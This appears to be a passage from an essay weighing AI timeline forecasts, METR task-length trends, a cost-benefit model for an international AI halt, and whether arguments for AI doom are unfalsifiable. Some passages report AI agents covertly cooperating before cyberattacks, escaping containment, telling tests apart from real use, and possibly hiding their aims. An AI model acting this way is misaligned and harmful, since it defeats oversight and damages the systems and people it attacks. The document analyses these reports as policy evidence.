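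A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. People are 80% sure that a task needs something close to general intelligence, and give a 20% chance that there is a shortcut nobody has found. The chance that a machine manages the task this year is 1% if it needs general intelligence and 20% if there is a shortcut. If a machine then does it, the two explanations have weights of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the shortcut is five times as likely. The belief that the task needed general intelligence falls from 80% to 17%, without anyone being dishonest or changing their standard for general intelligence.

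Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 fits this calculation well. AlphaGo's win in 2016 fits it less well, because the calculation uses only the fact that the machine succeeded, while Yudkowsky drew his conclusion from how AlphaGo won.

Breadth also matters, because it is easy to believe that a program that only plays chess relies on a shortcut, but much harder to believe that a model that writes software, proves theorems and translates poetry has a separate shortcut for each task. But the tasks may share a shortcut. A computer can check a proof or run code, so a model can practise on such problems endlessly and learn from each result. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, makes a similar point about mathematics. He says AI is starting to automate proof, but there is very little evidence so far that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium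 Prize problem without those abilities.

Forecasters had not thought these feats would be easy. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked people about the Olympiad gold medal that AI won in 2025. Subject experts gave it an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave it 2.3%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI reached that threshold in about a year. People who still discount such results may be right about what the machines lack, but they underestimated what machines could do without it.

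### What expert forecasts measure

Yudkowsky's last piece of evidence is a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 44 years. They asked others, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and that forecast reached a 50% chance after 121 years.

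An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the dates for all tasks and all occupations should be close together. Yudkowsky takes the 77-year gap as a sign that people were producing numbers they had no means of estimating. The order of the questions may also explain it. Before the question about all occupations, researchers had to give dates for four particular jobs and then for a job they expected machines to take over especially late. They put each job later than the one before, and may have felt bound to put "all occupations" later still. This explanation would not make the number more trustworthy. When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the two dates were 2047 and 2116, still 69 years apart.

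*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the most careful recent figures. It defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

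The staff asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The 2050 date is therefore a forecast of an agreed sign, which could come well after AGI itself. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before that autumn's mathematical results.

Those results changed some minds. Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In the debate he hosted two weeks later, Erdil put the chance of an explosive acceleration that yields such AI before 2029 at about 20%. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, put it above 50%. Patel says the two agreed on more than he had expected, including that the situation needs a serious plan either way.

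Well-informed people in 2026 therefore give dates from 2027 to the middle of the century, which is roughly the disagreement that A4 predicts. But the dates have also moved, mostly in one direction. If experts remained equally ignorant until the end, as Yudkowsky expected, there would be little reason for the dates to shift this way.

### A die or a countdown

One reader of the essay illustrated its main idea with a twenty-sided die that is rolled until a 1 comes up. The chance is 1/20 on each roll, so the average wait is 20 rolls. If no 1 has come up after fifty rolls, the average wait is still 20, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. Just before the 1 comes up, a perfectly rational forecaster will therefore still expect about 20 more rolls, and will be off by 19 without having made a mistake.

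In another game, somebody tosses a coin until it has come up heads ten times. The average wait at the start is again 20 tosses, but each head shortens the expected wait by two tosses, so after nine heads the forecaster will correctly say "about two more". The total number of tosses also varies much less. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far the result typically strays from the average, is √(10 × 0.5) / 0.5, or about 4.5 tosses, compared with √0.95 / 0.05, or about 19.5, for the die.

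Yudkowsky expects visible breakthroughs, but he thinks that after each one people still won't know how many more they need. This fits neither game, and is closer to a coin game in which nobody knows how many heads it takes, and each head has a one in ten chance of being the last one needed. Each head feels like progress, but the chance of finishing on any toss is 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, the same as with the twenty-sided die, so the average remaining wait never shortens. It would shorten if the players had a rough idea of the total, such as between eight and twelve heads. So the dispute is about whether anyone has a rough idea of how many breakthroughs are needed.

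METR's task-length series is the best-known attempt to measure the distance to AGI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at about four months since then.

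METR's time horizon trend looks a lot like a countdown. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching 80 hours, or two working weeks, would take 4.7 more doublings, and reaching 2,000 hours, about a year's work, would take 9.3. At four months per doubling, those dates are the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. At the older pace of seven months, they are early 2029 and late 2031. Measurement errors change these dates surprisingly little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long humans take could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

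People using the series have still underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted in January that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by December, and the May measurement was already close to that, more than seven months early.

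Time horizons are also becoming a less reliable measure of AI progress. METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

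Naam's more basic objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Some forecasters convert scores on other tests into METR's units, and by that method the best model of 1 September could do tasks of 26.7 hours. Naam compares this with OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, where the equivalent figure is 133 times smaller, or about 12 minutes. Starting from 12 minutes, models would reach the 80-hour mark in the middle of 2029 instead of the end of 2027, even at the four-month pace, and Naam argues that the real pace is much slower. Part of the gap may exist because some of the jobs that staff hand to an AI are impossible. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a large gap at the research group Epoch AI. None of the six leading models tested there met the standard expected of employees, including the two that top Epoch's own index of test scores.

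A delay of a year or two would not by itself make the arrival of AGI unpredictable. The bigger doubt is whether the trend toward longer tasks leads to AGI at all. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. If that kind of judgement develops as models complete longer and longer checkable tasks, AGI is a few years away and people can watch it approach. If it needs a discovery that nobody has made, the trend could continue past 2,000 hours without reaching AGI, and the date of the discovery would be very hard to predict. On the other hand, Cotra suggests that agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might be able to keep going on projects of any size, because long projects mostly break down into shorter ones. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, but it might work for a surprisingly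 large class of software projects, and then AGI would be closer than anyone's chart shows.

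## Whether the lack of a sign justifies acting now

Forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century, which makes A4 look fairly safe for now. But the lack of any future alarm is reason enough only for a small request, like the few hours a year Yudkowsky was asking of researchers in 2017. A worldwide halt that might last for decades is a much bigger request and needs a better argument.

### Aliens due in thirty years

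Yudkowsky opens his case against waiting with an observation by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. If astronomers discovered an alien spaceship that they knew would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Yudkowsky adds that if somebody proposed to do nothing yet, a sensible listener would ask for a schedule of what to start and when, and that anybody without one would just be procrastinating.

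Russell's example is a good answer to people who say that AGI is too far off to think about. But his astronomers already have an agreed sign, because they can see the ship, whereas the dispute about AI is largely about whether anything comparable is on its way. The example also recommends thinking about the problem, which takes little effort. Some defences against the aliens would need all thirty years, and others could wait until the last five. A treaty is urgent only if it is slow to arrange and AGI may come early, as A3 and A6 claim, and the example doesn't show whether those claims are true.

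### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky doubts that a government planning to respond when the signs get stronger would do so. He bases this on his law of continued failure, which holds that a system competent enough to react well to a disaster would have been competent enough to avoid the original mistake. His example is a country that uses a nine-digit number as everybody's password for bank accounts and credit applications. He did not expect such a country to correct itself after a hundred million of the numbers leaked.

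He was presumably thinking of the credit bureau Equifax, which had announced a month earlier that hackers had taken the Social Security numbers of more than 140 million Americans. The prediction has held up well. Congress made credit freezes free in 2018, but Americans still identify themselves to banks with their Social Security numbers. Yudkowsky had seen a similar pattern among MIRI's donors. People who gave one year tended to give the next, while those who planned to give "next year" often still had the same plan a year later.

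Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, applied the law to Covid. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, to work on government policy towards biological risks as practice for AI. His test was whether the world could ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought this should be far easier than restraining AI, because the only economic force behind the research was "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool". By late 2022 the world was nowhere near a ban, and the US government was still funding the work. Soares concluded that anyone who expects governments to behave better after a warning shot must explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

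Covid is a weaker test than Soares makes it. Nobody has established that research caused the pandemic, so governments that left the research alone were not ignoring a clear sign. President Trump did order a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous kinds in May 2025, but this came five years late and applied to only one country. Readers of Soares's post also cited cases of governments acting firmly, sometimes before any harm, including the Y2K computer bug, asteroid tracking and the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. A defender of Soares replied that AGI is much harder than any of these, so a government that performed as well as it did on Y2K would still fail. That may be true, but then the argument rests on the difficulty of AGI, and Covid adds little to it.

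The law also has clear exceptions. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than a hundred people died. No law had required the company to test it for safety. Congress made such testing mandatory the following June, but reformers already had a text because their bill had been stuck there since 1933. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* describes a similar personal experience. ChatGPT came as a shock that changed the essay writer's course, but only because the writer had spent years working out beforehand what such an event would mean. According to the essay, several earlier AI warning shots came to nothing because even the experts disagreed about what was happening.

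By 2026 governments were taking small steps in response to AI itself. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, report that OpenAI first limited its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it. The public got access on 9 July. Later that month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and members of Congress demanded urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). A short delay to one product is much less than a treaty, but it is more than one would expect from the law of continued failure.

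### A small model of waiting

Signing a treaty now saves p × L × q on average, where p is the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, L is the loss it would cause, and q is the chance that a treaty would prevent the catastrophe.

A government that waits may still save that much, but only if three things happen. A sign has to appear (probability s), officials have to recognise it (r), and it has to leave them enough time (t). All three probabilities assume that the danger is real. Waiting therefore works with probability s·r·t, and acting now is better when

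p × L × q × (1 − s·r·t) > the cost of acting early.

The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates. If L is 100, a cost of 1 is a hundredth of what the catastrophe would destroy. With s = 0.6, r = 0.5 and t = 0.4, s·r·t is 0.12. If p is 0.05 and q is 0.5, the left side is 0.05 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.88 = 2.2. Lowering p to 0.001 reduces it to 0.044. The table gives the left side for other values of s·r·t.

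| Chance of catastrophe (p) | No usable sign (s·r·t = 0) | s·r·t = 0.12 | s·r·t = 0.5 | Reliable sign (s·r·t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

Removing any remaining chance of a usable sign raises the value of acting now from 2.2 to 2.5, whereas cutting p from 5% to 0.1% divides that value by fifty. The term in brackets can never exceed 1, so the lack of an alarm cannot make a treaty worth more than p × L × q. A reliable alarm would be a strong reason to wait, but the lack of one is not a reason to think disaster is likely.

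If p is 0.9, which is close to what MIRI's research leaders believe, the left side is 39.6, and it would still be 4.5 with a sign that works nine times in ten. People that worried hardly need the fire alarm argument, and it doesn't change the decision of people who put p at 0.1%, but it can change the decision of somebody in between. If p is 5% and acting early costs 2, that person should act now when s·r·t is 0.12 but wait when it is 0.5. Everyone else's decision depends on the evidence about p, including any evidence from today's AI systems.

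The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such calculations altogether in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no past record or precise model, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor do think research could show whether the danger is real, just as further measurements settled whether the asteroid YR4, which astronomers had given a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, was a threat.

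Finding the value of p at which acting early breaks even partly answers the objection to such sums. If acting early costs 1, the break-even value is 1 / (100 × 0.5 × 0.88), or about 2.3%. If it costs 5, the value is about 11%. A minister then only has to judge whether p is above or below that value, and a minister who refuses a treaty has in effect already made that judgement. But this does not help much, because reasonable estimates fall on both sides.

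Narayanan and Kapoor then appeal to legitimacy, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Combined with A4, this principle would forbid a halt even if the danger were real, because reasonable people would never stop disagreeing about it. Advocates of a halt can fairly complain that this amounts to demanding a fire alarm. But without some such principle, any group that is frightened enough could demand restrictions on everyone else.

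### Would the argument stop every feared technology?

Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Nobody could have expected a smaller black hole to appear first as a warning, so s was about zero. But the lack of a warning was no reason to ban the machine, because p was negligible. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without harm.

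We can therefore use the model to tell feared technologies apart, as long as somebody has a reasoned value for p. This stops working if L can grow without limit. Some people value extinction as the loss of every life that might ever follow, and with L at a million, even a p of 0.001 gives 440. Almost any scare about the end of the world would then justify almost any measure. A treaty advocate who wants to persuade people outside the movement would do better to argue from a sizeable p than from an enormous L.

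Governments have overreacted to more ordinary fears too. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US senator drafted a bill to criminalise putting any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But they concede that Americans accepted wider FBI surveillance in response to terrorism with dynamite. These precedents do not settle the matter, because nobody thought that encryption or bomb recipes could kill everyone.

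Narayanan and Kapoor also have a more practical worry. They expect advocates to demand more as AI improves if they cannot say where they would stop, for instance whether they would restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries. MIRI's drafters have at least written down most of their limits, including the number of chips an unmonitored site may hold. A ratified treaty also gets more democratic scrutiny than the emergency orders that Narayanan and Kapoor object to most.

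### What acting too early costs

The first drawback of acting early is the loss of benefits. Under MIRI's proposal, people would go without whatever stronger systems might do for medicine and science over decades, and some who would have been cured would die. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, nobody can reliably estimate this loss, and advocates would be wrong to treat it as zero.

Early rules can also freeze a technology in the form it had when the rules were written. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a law that labels a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", although tasks within it range from deciding claims to reading scanned text. They worry more about concentration. If only a few companies can build powerful AI, many products will depend on the same few models and share their flaws, much as the widespread use of Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Only those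 companies' own researchers will have the deep access that safety work needs. An interviewer in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* fears that strict controls would give governments extraordinary authority over information and business, and would benefit the best-connected firms most.

Part of this criticism does not apply to MIRI's treaty. A licence that lets three companies build superintelligence concentrates power in those companies, but a halt binds them too. The treaty would instead give power to the governments that run the inspections and keep the lists of chips. If those governments used it badly, or secretly built what they had forbidden to everyone else, the treaty might make a catastrophe more likely. In the model, q would then be negative, and a larger p would make the treaty look worse. Advocates tend to argue about p, but many of their opponents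 are disputing q.

People can think AI is extremely dangerous and still oppose a halt. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer from AI's gradual early effects that it resembles past technologies. But it concludes that the West must not slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. This position assumes that no agreement would hold, which is again a claim about q.

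### Learning, and the time treaties take

Waiting could let governments learn whether the danger is real before they pay for a treaty, a benefit the simple model leaves out. Suppose p is either 10% or zero, with even odds, and a treaty costs 2 and works half the time. In the dangerous case it saves 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 = 5, so signing now gains 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 on average. If a year's research could reveal the truth, governments would sign only in the dangerous case, gaining 5 − 2 = 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. Waiting the year is better unless, in the dangerous case, the delay has more than a 40% chance of making the treaty come too late.

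That is a powerful reason to wait, but the research has to convince the governments concerned. If there is a one in four chance that it does, and they would never sign an agreement otherwise, the 1.5 shrinks to less than 0.4 and signing now is better. The value of learning therefore depends on getting something close to the agreed sign that A4 rules out, at least among the people who would have to sign. A halt would also slow some of the learning, because researchers could study existing systems but not stronger ones.

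Advocates add that treaties take years, so governments should start before they are sure. Narayanan and Kapoor note that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although uranium is much harder to get than the knowledge of how to build AI. Slow diplomacy makes waiting worse. If it halves t, from 0.4 to 0.2, the left side of the model rises from 2.2 to 2.35. But it also makes a treaty begun today less likely to be ready in time. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as a result, the left side drops to 0.47. A treaty that took thirteen years, like the one on the ozone layer, would be ready in 2039. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a one in four chance of AGI by then, assuming it comes this century, so the treaty would probably be in time. If Patel is right about 2030, it would be far too late.

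Diplomats can also move quickly when most of the work is already done. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had discussed banning nuclear tests since the 1950s without reaching an agreement. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they took less than two weeks to agree on a ban covering all tests except those underground. A government that is unsure about signing a halt could therefore begin negotiating one now, which has few drawbacks.

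### The evidence dilemma

AI policy in general faces the same problem, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no particular policy. They found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity, but for risks from future systems they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They judged that AI at the time could not yet escape human control. They also judged that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability, which lowers r.

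A new UN scientific panel went a little further in July 2026, warning that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only after their chance to act has gone, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is close to the fire alarm argument. It is not quite an independent endorsement, because Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel, chaired the international report and has signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. By September he was relying more on existing evidence. In a speech at the UN Security Council, he described AI agents that had escaped their containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks, and he urged its members to act now.

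Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are suspicious of politicians and companies who ask for more evidence before acting. They print unlabelled quotations from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990 and members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill in 2024, and invite readers to match each to its source, which is hard. They also found that five of the seventeen academics behind a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had business ties that the article did not disclose. This is a good reason to look hard at who is asking for delay, but it does not show that AI is dangerous, since people can make the same arguments about a risk that really is small.

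More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind, but it is no reason to postpone rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register powerful models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They list fifteen such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, and Britain and Canada one each.

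MIRI's treaty includes rules that would produce evidence, such as declaring data centres and monitoring large training runs, and it also bans the largest runs, which is the most drastic kind of limit. The argument from thin evidence therefore supports the declaration and monitoring rules much better than the ban. Suppose that reporting rules raised r from 0.5 to 0.8 and that a prepared shutdown plan, perhaps with triggers agreed beforehand, raised t from 0.4 to 0.8. Then s·r·t would rise from 0.12 to 0.384. With p at 5%, these preparations would be worth 2.5 × 0.264 = 0.66, and the advantage of an immediate halt over waiting would fall from 2.2 to 1.54. For someone who puts the harm from a halt at 2, preparing is better than halting immediately.

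Reporting rules are clearly needed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes two further incidents that happened before the Hugging Face attack but came to light only after it, one involving the software library RubyGems in May 2026 and the other an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI also recommends keeping options open, on the assumption that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. *Radical Optionality*, which sets out the same approach, warns that uncertainty makes delay tempting but that delay has its own risks.

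Narayanan and Kapoor also support evidence-seeking rules. Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks wherever they come from. To guard against AI-assisted bioterrorism, for example, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. Treaty advocates could accept most of this, though it would not protect against the superintelligence in A1.

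The two camps disagree about models that anybody can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour such models because they spread power and help defenders. They also advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. But, as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall such a model after its release. Each stronger one that a company publishes makes a later halt harder to enforce. A government that follows Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on these models therefore gives up some of the time it would need if it turned out to be wrong.

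## What critics mean when they call the position unfalsifiable

Most of the case for an early halt rests on the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts. MIRI's research leaders put that chance above 90%. Critics call this estimate "unfalsifiable", meaning that no possible observation would lower it. The term comes from the philosophy of science, where it has a stricter meaning than it usually has in arguments about AI.

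### Popper, Lakatos and the immunizing move

Karl Popper, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, held that a scientific theory has to rule something out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his contrast between Einstein's theory of gravity and Freud's psychoanalysis. Einstein's theory implied that the Sun bends starlight twice as much as Newton's theory allowed, so Arthur Eddington's measurement during the 1919 eclipse was bound to contradict at least one of them. Freud's followers could explain opposite actions. If a man pushed a child into the water to drown it, they could attribute this to repression, and if he dived in to save the child, to sublimation of the same desire. Popper did not think unfalsifiable theories were necessarily false or meaningless. He thought Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy was untestable at first and that later astronomers found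 ways to test it.

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought Popper's rule was too strict for how good scientists work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he pictured a hard core of claims that scientists refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of lesser assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. For example, when Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They worked out where the planet had to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Lakatos accepted such adjustments, but he called a line of research "degenerating" when its defenders kept making them without predicting any new fact that turned out to be true.

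Boudry and Braeckman (2011), in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, studied how bad theories survive. A believer may bring in an outside argument to protect the theory, or the theory may have a protective feature of its own. Both kinds of immunizing move protect a claim from evidence without adding any testable content. *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day* (Boudry, 2013) gives an example from parapsychology. When tests of psychic powers fail, some researchers suggest that sceptical observers give off a negative force, "catapsi", which cancels the powers out. This could excuse any failed test, and it predicts nothing new. Boudry is even more suspicious if nothing limits when people may use the excuse, or if they forget about it whenever the results suit them. He doesn't think believers usually plan any of this.

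### Three targets

Critics of the treaty advocates direct the charge at the theory that superintelligence would be lethal (A1 and A2), the claim that no agreed sign will come first (A4), and how the advocates behave in debate.

The lethality theory rules out the possibility that a superintelligence built with today's methods would leave people alive and in charge, so it is falsifiable in Popper's sense. Critics complain that it rules out nothing we could observe before a superintelligence is built.

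A4, the claim that no agreed sign will come in time, is easier to test than the opposing claim, "A clear sign will come, so we can wait". A single agreed sign that left governments time to act would refute A4, just as one black swan refutes "all swans are white". The opposing claim is more like "there are unicorns somewhere", which no failed search can refute, because however long people have waited, the sign could still come later.

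Refuting A4 would do little to help opponents of a treaty. Suppose that next year the main governments and AI companies all publicly accepted, with time to spare, that superintelligence would kill everyone. A4 would be false, but they would have agreed that A1 is true. A4 could also be true because there is no danger to agree about. A4 coming true is therefore no evidence for A1, and advocates should not treat continuing disagreement among experts as evidence for the lethality theory.

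How advocates treat adverse evidence is a separate matter from whether their theory is testable or true. Popper thought Marx's theory had been testable, since Marx predicted that revolution would come first in the most developed economies. When it came in poorer ones, his followers blamed counter-revolutionaries and did not say what people should expect instead. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, whom Boudry quotes, made a similar distinction about Freud. He wrote that whether a theory is falsifiable is a matter of logic, whereas refusing to accept adverse evidence is "an all too human property" of its defenders.

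Boudry replies that a theory can't always be separated from its defenders' excuses. Many parapsychologists regard the failure of psychic powers to appear under scrutiny as one of their main discoveries, so the excuse is part of the theory. Similarly, if a weak AI system behaves well, an advocate of the lethality theory can say that its aims hardly matter yet because it has so few options. If a strong system behaves well, the advocate can say that it may be hiding its aims. Each reply is reasonable, but together they mean that good behaviour would be little evidence against the theory at any stage. This seems to me the most serious criticism of the lethality theory itself.

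*The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (2020), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes the same difficulty. A detective has to allow that the real culprit may have planted the evidence, so a lack of proof early in an investigation is no reason to drop a suspicion. But there is no clear point at which the suspicion becomes paranoid. For AI, evidence that does not depend on behaviour would resolve this difficulty, but engineers don't yet have a way to get it, such as a reliable method of reading a system's aims from its internal numbers.

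### The argument of "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The fullest statement of the charge is the essay that Barnett and colleagues published in November 2025. Mechanize's business is automating work with AI, so a worldwide halt would hurt it. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong. Their case that the theory is unfalsifiable fills out R2 and R3, and it goes roughly like this:

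M1. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about AI trained with methods like today's, so today's AI ought to supply evidence for it.

Their main chapter on the subject offers almost none. It contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company.

When AI systems behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained the systems to sound friendly, and that most of the goals that could produce friendliness now would turn out badly in a stronger system.

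One could say the same about anyone's behaviour. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make AI with today's abilities friendly. Afterwards they said their theory had been compatible with both all along.

M6. So the theory only explains results after the fact, and it is a poor guide for public policy.

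M2 is a complaint about how the book makes its case. Readers discussing the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a logical argument can be good evidence without any experiment, particularly about behaviour that only very capable systems would show. That is fair, but a logical argument is only as reliable as its premises, and A1 relies on a factual premise about what training does to a neural network.

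The cookies in M4 are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose one colleague in a million is a poisoner, and poisoners are just as likely as kind people to bring cookies. When a colleague brings cookies, the chance that they are a poisoner is still one in a million. We eat the cookies because we know from long experience that colleagues almost never poison anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that friendly behaviour can be weak evidence. We have no comparable experience of superintelligence, so the analogy only works for somebody who already thinks hostile AI is very unlikely.

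M5 is the strongest step because it is Lakatos's complaint about degenerating research programmes. If a major development surprises a theory's defenders and they then say it fits the theory, they have adjusted the "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that shields the theory's core from refutation. They could answer the complaint by using the adjusted theory to predict something new.

The charge of unfalsifiability also conflicts with another claim in the essay. Barnett and colleagues write that Y&S's theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely, if ever, happens. If the theory predicts this, it is falsifiable, and they think the evidence is already going against it. They could reply that the theory makes the prediction and its defenders refuse to be held to it, but then their charge is against the defenders,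 not the theory.

Much of the rest of the essay argues that the theory is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who survived and had children but produced people who crave ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that selection can only change genes, which hold nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every number in the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, since a child raised where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too. One forum reader answered that engineers do adjust every number, but with a scoring rule so simple that it would easily fit into DNA, so their control is much cruder than it sounds. Researchers can investigate this disagreement by experiment, so at least part of the theory is testable.

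Barnett and colleagues also compare the theory to theology, because it concerns ultrapowerful beings that do not exist, relies on long chains of reasoning and ends with the end of the world. They would not say the same of the flat-Earth theory, which is false but at least starts from observation. The comparison adds little to M1–M6, and some of these features also appear in physics, where people reasoned at length about atomic bombs before any existed.

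### Barnett in 2024, Collier and Kraus

Barnett had been making this complaint since before Mechanize was founded. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) announced that MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Barnett commented on the post that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, which makes their theories "appear unfalsifiable". On this view, anyone confident enough to forecast extinction should also be able to forecast some smaller event that would come before it.

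Barnett put the chance of extinction from AI this century, without a global pause, at under 20%. That is far below MIRI's estimate but not obviously low enough to rule out a treaty. In the simple model of waiting, with a 0.12 chance of a usable sign, a p of 10% makes early action worth 4.4% of what the catastrophe would destroy (100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.88 = 4.4). Barnett would answer that a halt would sacrifice more than that, since AI will most likely be very good for people alive today. Barnett and MIRI would therefore still disagree about policy even if MIRI produced a perfectly testable theory.

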